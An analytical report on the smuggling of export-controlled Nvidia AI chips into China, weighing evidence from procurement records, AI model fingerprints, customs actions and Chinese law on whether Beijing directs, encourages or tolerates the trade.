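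The case against state direction is stronger. Megaspeed came out of Kang's existing business circle, a private customer paid for much of its growth, and Kang was taken into custody while others took over the company. If the state merely encouraged the trade, these facts together are perhaps four times as likely as they would be if a ministry set the goals and gave the orders. That estimate already allows for the contact that a ministry directing the company would certainly have had with its executives.

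An analyst who began with equal confidence in the three views would then assign about 57 per cent to encouragement, 29 per cent to commercial evasion and 14 per cent to direction. These ratios are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. If the MSS contacts turned out to be routine requests for information unrelated to the servers, encouragement and commercial evasion would each have a probability of about 44 per cent.

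State direction would become the leading explanation if investigators traced Shao's financing to a state body that had also told him what to buy. Shao is out of reach, but Sun, who has pleaded guilty, worked with the brokers who had customers in China. If he testifies at Liaw's trial, he may be able to identify those customers.

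## Who ends up with the chips

If the Chinese state directed the smuggling, it would also decide who got the chips. Public records show that dozens of state and military bodies bought or tried to buy restricted Nvidia chips, but most wanted only a server or two. The largest known users are private AI companies, and some rent chips abroad instead of importing them.

### What the procurement records count

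Chinese public bodies advertise many of their purchases, and they can openly ask for restricted chips because buying them is legal in China. A tender lists what the buyer wants and an award notice names the winning supplier, but neither shows that the goods arrived.

The largest study of military buyers is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them named specific AI chips. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA, and their supplier network consisted of 374 companies.

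According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), some records show suppliers agreeing to deliver the chips, but none documents the final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military, but the records are direct evidence only of demand. Some of the chips probably did arrive, since suppliers don't usually bid for contracts they don't expect to fulfill.

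Some of these requests also didn't require a workaround, because the period starts three years before the chip controls and the A800 records date from the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell that chip to ordinary Chinese customers.

For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS studied universities and research institutes by searching Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 each. Many were hidden in large orders for other equipment. For example, an institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four A100s as part of a communications platform.

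The group also cites Shanghai Maritime University, which wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal. The university had not yet awarded the contract, so the total of 56 may include some chips that nobody had bought.

For its other count, C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or about nine chips at the universities' average price. Trade data are better evidence that chips moved, but the recipient on a customs record is often a trader, not the end user.

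The best evidence that state institutions have the chips comes from their own statements. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* found a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertising that his laboratory owned eight H200s. Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities wrote in a paper that they had used four H200s. Baptista (2026) found notices in which two universities with military ties, Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, said they had acquired Super Micro systems with four and eight A100s.

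Much newer chips have also turned up at a state-owned company. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia responded by calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Telecom companies host customers' equipment, so the chips may not have belonged to China Telecom.

### The AI companies

DeepSeek is the most prominent company accused of using smuggled chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on Blackwell chips that were first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them. After the chips passed inspection there, smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such an operation and called the idea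 "farfetched", according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*, a trade-press report.

Two months later a senior Trump administration official made a similar allegation to Reuters. The official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical signs of having used them (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official wouldn't say how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

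Technical evidence followed in November 2026. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. Will DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched for the chip type and settings that would reproduce them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, he reports that the traces in six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell chips, while those in earlier models from the same companies match the older Hopper generation. He confirmed the result for one DeepSeek model and one Moonshot model by reproducing the numbers on real Blackwell hardware.

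DePue acknowledges that this shows only how the companies created the starting numbers, not that they did the rest of the training on the same chips. The method also can't show where the chips were, because a rented chip in Malaysia would leave the same traces as a smuggled one in Inner Mongolia. The finding is therefore good evidence that these companies used Blackwell chips, but not that they smuggled them.

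Moonshot may have both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, as the US government says it did, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). Ferreira says the company got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If that is right, Moonshot acted against the policy of at least one part of the Chinese state, which is hard to reconcile with a plan directed by Beijing.

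Some of the rental deals are very large. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, arranged to use 36,000 B200s worth $2.5 billion through Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. Nvidia and US regulators said the deal was legal, according to The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026). A Chinese start-up rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips from an Indonesian firm. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any chips, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Both deals predate the November 2026 rule and are well above its threshold of roughly 760 H100s.

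ByteDance's deal alone involves more than 600 times as many chips as C4ADS found in university purchases. But the rented chips stay outside China, so they shouldn't be counted as smuggled.

### The state's share of the trade

The table relies on generous assumptions to compare the documented state purchases with Epoch AI's estimates of the whole trade. It counts every chip as one H100-equivalent, although an A100 is much weaker. The military total includes eight chips for each of WireScreen's 540 requests, as if all had been filled. It also includes eight more for each of the 474 nodes in the largest contract, a computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology. That cluster cost about $116,000 per node, so it probably contained fewer chips or older ones.

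The last row describes a plan, under which the state-owned site in Yiwu County would get 70 per cent of the 115,000 restricted chips intended for western China.

| Users | H100-equivalents, at most | Compared with Epoch AI's median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and institutes in the C4ADS study | 56 | 0.02% of about 260,000 smuggled in a period of the same length |
| Military buyers in the WireScreen study | about 8,100 | 1.2% of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025 |
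| Planned state-owned site in Yiwu County | about 80,000 | 12% of 660,000 |

The first two figures are far below the one-tenth share at which state encouragement could plausibly explain much of the trade. But they certainly underestimate what the state buys. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Reuters' *Tech war*, a 2024 study of tenders, found its examples in public databases that cover only a fraction of state purchases and omit secret military ones.

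Some buyers also avoid naming the chips, so a search for "H200" would miss their tenders. At least seven Chinese institutions issued tenders for "domestic chips", and several specified 141 gigabytes of memory, which matches the H200 but no Chinese chip then in production. Live in the Future attributes the finding to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research group.

A contractor can also buy chips for a state user. In October 2025 a company in Hubei province filed a plan to deploy 128 H200 servers for China Unicom, a state-owned telecom company. If each server held eight chips, the project would need about 1,000 chips, or 18 times the C4ADS total.

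Universities and institutes would account for a tenth of the trade only if they had bought about 470 times as many chips as C4ADS found. The records may well omit nine-tenths of their purchases, but are much less likely to omit 99.8 per cent. The Yiwu site alone could account for a tenth if all its chips were smuggled. Investigators would therefore learn more about the state's share by inspecting a few large data centres than by reading thousands more university tenders.

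The studies can't measure the private share either, because private companies don't have to publish tenders, so a search of government records turns up government buyers. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reporters who spoke to traders in 2024 found much bigger deals, including one shipment of more than 2,000 chips worth $103 million. The buyer could have been private or public.

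### Whether the Chinese military needs Nvidia

Nvidia argues that China's military has no need for its products. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. He said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military uses, "with millions to spare", and that it would make no sense for the PLA to depend on American technology. The company also dismissed the purchases as "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" in a statement to The Wire China for *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

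The tenders show that PLA units kept requesting the chips anyway, including for two jobs that need far fewer than 100,000 of them. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) describes a military laboratory that requested 16 H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In January 2024 a cyber unit sought four A100 servers and required that they support hashcat, a password-cracking program.

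Rizzo's figure applies to training a leading model from scratch, but the PLA can start from a model that a company has already trained. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs* quotes the analyst Michael Deng as saying that one server with eight H200s is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and would do so much faster than Chinese chips.

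The military can also benefit from chips it never owns. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems that use DeepSeek models, including one to analyse flight paths and another to control groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. A chip that a private company smuggles for commercial reasons may therefore help the PLA, even if no officer was involved in the purchase.

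Nvidia is probably right that the PLA doesn't depend on large numbers of its chips. Many of the tenders McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and both researchers say the documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips. But Nvidia wants permission to sell to China, and its argument doesn't explain why military buyers go to such trouble to get its chips if they don't need them.

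The small number of chips the PLA seeks is more relevant to who runs the trade than how it uses them. If the PLA wants thousands of smuggled chips, its demand can't explain a trade in hundreds of thousands. A state plan on that scale would have to mainly supply commercial AI companies or large public data centres.

### Customers and directors

None of the published examples from these studies shows a PLA unit or any other state body instructing anyone to get chips past the controls. Without such an instruction, a unit that buys chips through a tender is acting only as a customer.

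The suppliers include many ordinary businesses. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that 23 companies on Nvidia's list of Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 from military-linked buyers, most of them on the Entity List. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Not every deal included Nvidia products, and one partner said none of its military contracts did. Nvidia said being listed as a partner doesn't mean a company receives products from it.

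Military buyers also had trouble getting what they wanted. After the US controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the main research institutes of the PLA's cyber force, failed to complete some purchases and had to re-advertise them in a different form. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and using new kinds of suppliers.

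If a ministry had been directing a large supply line, an institute this important should have been among the first to get chips. Its difficulties are therefore moderate evidence against state direction in those years. They are weaker evidence about the MSS working group, which may not have existed until late 2024. The most important military projects may also have had a secret supply and never needed to advertise.

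The strongest hint of state direction in the WireScreen study concerns the smallest suppliers. Some were shell companies with a single employee that only bid to supply one buyer on the Entity List. The buyer might have set up the shell itself and told it what to obtain abroad, which would be state direction of those purchases. But the shell could also belong to a well-connected salesman who makes his living from one customer. To tell which, investigators would need to know who founded the company and who paid for the chips before delivery.

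The disguises in the tenders are harder to interpret. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the purchase would look domestic. This could hide the chips from American investigators, and also from the buyer's own superiors, because Chinese rules encourage the military to use home-grown technology. If the unit was hiding them from its superiors, it would be working around Beijing's policy as well as Washington's.

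### What allocation by plan would look like

If the state distributed smuggled chips according to a plan, it should have a list of approved users, with a quantity and priority for each. Low-priority buyers would go without when chips were scarce.

Beijing can ration chips among named companies when they are imported legally. In January 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy about 400,000 H200s while other companies waited, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. It also considered requiring buyers to buy a certain number of Chinese chips with each order. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that smaller companies with less urgent needs were being drawn towards domestic chips.

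Nobody has published a comparable list for smuggled chips. The known buyers look more like institutions with money to spend than national priorities. They include a military medical university that wanted eight H200s for medical AI and biosurveillance, and Shanghai Maritime University, with its container terminal. A planner short of advanced chips would probably not put a container terminal ahead of the Jiangnan Institute. But most of these purchases are too small to be good evidence of where the bulk of the chips went.

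DeepSeek's alleged Blackwell chips would fit a state plan better, since a government choosing which companies to supply would probably include one of its leading AI developers. But DeepSeek also had the money and a commercial reason to buy them. Stronger evidence of a plan would be a dealer turning down a higher offer because an official had reserved the chips for DeepSeek.

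## How Beijing treats the trade at home

Since the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities have worked harder to keep out the Nvidia chips that Washington allows than the ones it restricts. They have told companies not to buy the legal chips, searched for them at ports and left a large stock of them in Hong Kong. Meanwhile, dealers in Shenzhen have kept selling restricted chips in shops. A government would be unlikely to act this way if it were directing smugglers to bring in as much computing power as possible, but it might if it also wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

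### From the H20 to the H200

Until 2025, Chinese customs officers did little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duties, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. The government's attitude changed soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. It pointed to American claims that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors.

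The CAC had some reason to worry about tracking. A month earlier, Grunewald and Fist had recommended that chip designers add software that would let owners prove a chip was not in China. But if the CAC thought Hopper chips were unsafe, it should also have worried about the smuggled H100s in Chinese data centres. It took no public action against those, so security was probably not its only concern.

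Regulators next advised companies against buying the H20. In mid-September the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering and testing all Nvidia products, including the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Senior officials had decided that domestic chips now performed about as well as the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. In the same month the Chinese government accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law, as Fortune's *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws* (2025) reported. Publicly owned data centres already had to get more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers.

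The H200 was harder to dismiss because no Chinese chip matched it. Chinese customs officers still refused to let it in when Washington opened sales in January 2026, according to sources cited in DW's *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* (2026). Beijing reportedly authorised some purchases that month, but in late February a US enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

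Beijing began to relent in July. Officials told leading AI companies that they could apply for limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. That is modest, since a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times. Applicants had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

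In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to only about 80,000 chips, and Kessler's testimony suggests that earlier sales were tiny. Either Nvidia had not yet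 booked most of the stock as sold, or the two people overstated it.

Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped its licensed shipments, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. So for now, Beijing mainly has to decide what to do with the chips in Hong Kong.

| Chip | US position | Visible action by Chinese authorities |
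|---|---|---|
| H20 | Sales allowed again from July 2025 | Summoned Nvidia, discouraged purchases, inspected shipments |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Nvidia designed it for legal sale in China | Told big companies to stop ordering it, inspected shipments |
| H200 | Sales to approved buyers allowed from January 2026 | Blocked it, then let in small numbers |
| Blackwell chips such as the B300 | No sales allowed | Little, apart from a reported widening of port inspections |

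### Whether customs officers went after smugglers

The port inspections are the best evidence that Beijing has acted against smuggling. In autumn 2025, teams of customs officers began strict checks on semiconductor shipments at major ports, in coordination with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Three people told the Financial Times that the original purpose was to make sure companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D. One of them said officers had since extended the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch smuggled chips that breach US controls.

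Price quotes suggest that the Chinese inspections disrupted smuggling much less than the Super Micro prosecution in New York did. Serious disruption should have sharply raised the price of smuggled chips, but the markup on a B300 server was still small in late 2025 and rose steeply only after the prosecution the following spring. One or two quotes can't rule out that the inspections had an effect, particularly if dealers still had stock to sell.

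By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $860,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's import limits probably contributed to that increase by keeping legal H200s scarce. If so, the limits would also have raised profits for anyone who could bring the chips in another way. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

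Customs officials also looked into whether companies had falsely declared past chip imports. The only named target, the American trading firm Tower Research Capital, allegedly brought in $17 million of hardware for use at the Shanghai Futures Exchange. Investigators were checking whether customised processors and networking equipment matched the customs declaration, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*. Tower used specialised equipment rather than supplying chips to AI companies, so the case doesn't show a campaign against the chip trade.

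Hong Kong, which has its own customs service, does catch people smuggling computer parts towards the mainland. According to Hong Kong Customs, its officers X-rayed two cars at a border crossing on 6 November 2025, found false compartments, and seized 1,386 processors and 1,700 solid-state drives. The goods were ordinary computer parts worth about HK$4.8 million, roughly the price of one B300 server at the time.

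There is no known Chinese conviction or customs penalty for importing restricted AI chips. Even Kang Wei, the financier behind Megaspeed, is reportedly in custody over a different matter. Chinese authorities don't publish every case, so they may have fined some dealers quietly. But a government that wanted to deter smugglers would have good reason to publicise a few punishments.

### What Chinese law forbids

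"Smuggling" means different things in Washington and Beijing. Chinese law allows resale of the chips and treats smuggling as getting goods past Chinese customs by evading duties, import restrictions or inspection.

A dealer can therefore break American law without breaking Chinese law. For example, he might buy a server in Malaysia through a front company, lie to the American manufacturer about its destination, then declare it truthfully at the Chinese border and pay the duty. Chinese customs would have no obvious complaint unless Beijing had restricted that chip. If he labels the server as tea or toys all the way to Shenzhen, as some sellers have described to reporters, he breaks Chinese customs law too.

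Chinese officials could therefore prosecute many dealers without endorsing the American controls. But they could not easily prosecute anyone for violating those controls, because the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, in force since June 2021, forbids organisations and individuals to enforce or help enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" that foreign states adopt against Chinese citizens and organisations. Victims can sue whoever does so, as Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) explains in its account of the Chinese company Wingtech's suit against the chipmaker Nexperia.

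The most relevant judgment concerns surveillance cameras. In October 2022 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker on the Entity List, hired a Singapore shipping company to carry its parent's equipment to Panama, but the company then refused, citing US export controls. The Shanghai Maritime Court held that the refusal broke the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and awarded damages, even though neither party to the contract was a mainland company and the contract specified Singapore law, according to Morrison Foerster.

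China's Supreme People's Court publicised the decision in June 2026, which gives it considerable weight as a reference for later cases. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) adds that in November 2024 the Nanjing Maritime Court accepted a dispute under the same law despite a clause requiring arbitration in Singapore.

No published judgment applies this reasoning to AI chips. A buyer in Shenzhen might try it against a supplier who cancelled an order of H100s because of the US rules, but he would be going beyond the precedent. The Shanghai case concerned Chinese-made goods leaving China, and US law probably didn't require the carrier to refuse them. Delivering the H100s would be a crime under US law.

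The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence of a state plan. Governments seldom punish people for breaking another country's export rules, and Beijing regards these rules as illegitimate. It would probably not punish dealers for breaking them whether it was directing the dealers, helping them or taking no interest in them.

### Selling in the open

Dealers have behaved as if they had little to fear. In a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips, many with photographs. Where sellers gave a quantity, listings for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

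Grunewald and Fist warn that this figure is patchy and probably unreliable. Brokers can advertise chips they don't yet have, and several may be offering the same shipment. The openness of the listings is more informative than the total. Resellers and start-ups also told reporters that restricted chips were easy to get.

About a dozen small companies in China were offering to repair banned Nvidia chips by July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Two of these firms, both in Shenzhen, said they worked mostly on H100s, which the US had barred from sale in China before Nvidia launched them. Some buyers of restricted chips are public bodies. Between November 2023 and February 2024, 11 little-known retailers filled tenders for the chips, and the buyers included the Hubei Earthquake Administration, according to Taipei Times (2024).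 Nvidia said the products were widely available before the US tightened its rules, so some of these chips may have left the United States legally.

Chinese officials could also find some of the sales in tax records, as Bloomberg's reporters did. Invoices from China's State Taxation Administration show that Sharetronic sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025, for about $92 million. The invoices don't identify the exact chips, but every version of those servers would have contained chips under US controls, according to Tom's Hardware.

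Beijing can see a sale without approving of it. A tax clerk checks whether the seller has paid tax and has no reason to ask how a server got through Malaysia. Still, Beijing could identify many of the dealers from the invoices in its own records, so it is hard to argue that it leaves them alone because it can't find them. It has evidently not thought it worth the effort.

### Why a state short of chips would block them

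It is hard to explain why Beijing would direct a costly smuggling operation to get chips while turning away so many legal ones. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 and has more memory, so 600,000 of them would provide roughly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate. If the reported stockpile is right, Beijing could have had that computing power by approving the imports.

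Part of the answer could be the state's division over Nvidia, with the CAC and customs officers on one side and the MSS working group and local governments on the other. This explanation supports the encouragement view, because some state bodies would be helping a trade that others obstruct, but it counts against the idea that a single party commission runs the whole effort.

However, the state has been less divided than this suggests. The CAC and customs coordinated the 2025 crackdown, and the big technology companies mostly complied, at least with their legal orders. Beijing also kept H200 sales at zero for months. So the state can coordinate when it cares enough, and any disagreement is probably more about the smuggled chips than the legal ones.

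If the MSS were running a large supply line, customs inspections would sometimes have stopped its shipments, and someone would have had to get them released. No record of such a release has become public. One would be strong evidence of state help, and of state direction if the ministry had also placed the order.

**A stopgap within a plan for self-reliance**

Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the H200 approvals as a "middle-ground solution" to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while domestic chipmakers catch up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, similarly said that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

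Beijing's import conditions fit this account well. According to AsiaOne, Beijing let companies import H200s for training, where domestic chips are weakest, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Beijing also kept the numbers small and made each company justify its purchase.

A stopgap policy would also explain why Beijing tolerates smugglers while limiting legal imports. Hundreds of thousands of cheap, legal H200s would take customers from Huawei. Smuggled Blackwell servers sell for several times the American price, mostly to buyers who can't do the job with Chinese chips, so they do much less harm to Chinese chipmakers.

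Supporters of the direction view can argue from this that the MSS brings in Blackwell chips, which Washington won't sell, while other agencies keep out the H200s that would compete with domestic products. That plan is coherent, and the unused H200s wouldn't refute it. But a planner who wanted to limit Blackwell chips to the users who needed them most would not let shops sell them to whoever could pay. Beijing could also leave the smuggling to private dealers. The stopgap explanation therefore fits state encouragement at least as well as direction, and it also fits a private trade that Beijing finds convenient.

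**Beijing really wants to end its dependence on American chips.** David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips. He had supported selling the chip to China to bring American competition to Huawei's home market, and thought Beijing had seen through the strategy, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Sacks was citing news reports, not intelligence, but the CAC's order to stop buying all Nvidia products fits what he said.

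If this is the main explanation, it supports the commercial view. Dealers would be working against Beijing's policy as well as Washington's, because every smuggled server lets a Chinese company delay switching to Huawei.

A government so determined to end dependence on foreign chips should have gone after the dealers too, but Beijing has barely tried. It also gave way on the H200 when demand for computing power rose. Chinese companies are not acting as if they are about to give up Nvidia. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the US controls, with a combined list price above $35 billion. It is unclear whether Beijing will let all of the cards in.

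The stopgap explanation explains the most evidence, particularly the small H200 quotas and the rule about training. Beijing probably wants to end its dependence on Nvidia, but not so quickly that its AI companies run out of computing power. Disagreements between agencies may explain some of the remaining inconsistencies, such as public bodies buying foreign chips while other officials try to discourage such purchases.

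Beijing's treatment of legal chips is better evidence of who runs the smuggling than its tolerance of dealers, which fits all three views. Its willingness to go without so many H200s makes it less likely that the state directs the trade to get as much computing power as possible. The ministry could still be directing a small supply of Blackwell chips for particular users.

### What Beijing has denied

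Chinese officials have been more willing to attack the US controls than to discuss the smuggling. When reports of the H200 approvals appeared in July 2026, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, said China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and wanted to work with all parties to keep supply chains stable, according to The Straits Times. Liu didn't mention smuggled chips in the statement. China's customs service didn't answer the Financial Times's questions about its inspections, and two of the main economic ministries didn't answer Reuters's questions about the H200 stockpile.

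Beijing's firmest denials are of spying allegations involving Alice Huang. They don't address whether Megaspeed's servers went to China or whether other restricted chips arrive there. The MSS has said nothing about its reported working group.

This silence has a diplomatic advantage. Condemning the smuggling would imply that the American rules deserved respect and lead Washington to ask why the shops in Shenzhen were still open, while defending it would strengthen the case for tighter controls. Officials would have these reasons to keep quiet even if none of them had ever helped a smuggler.
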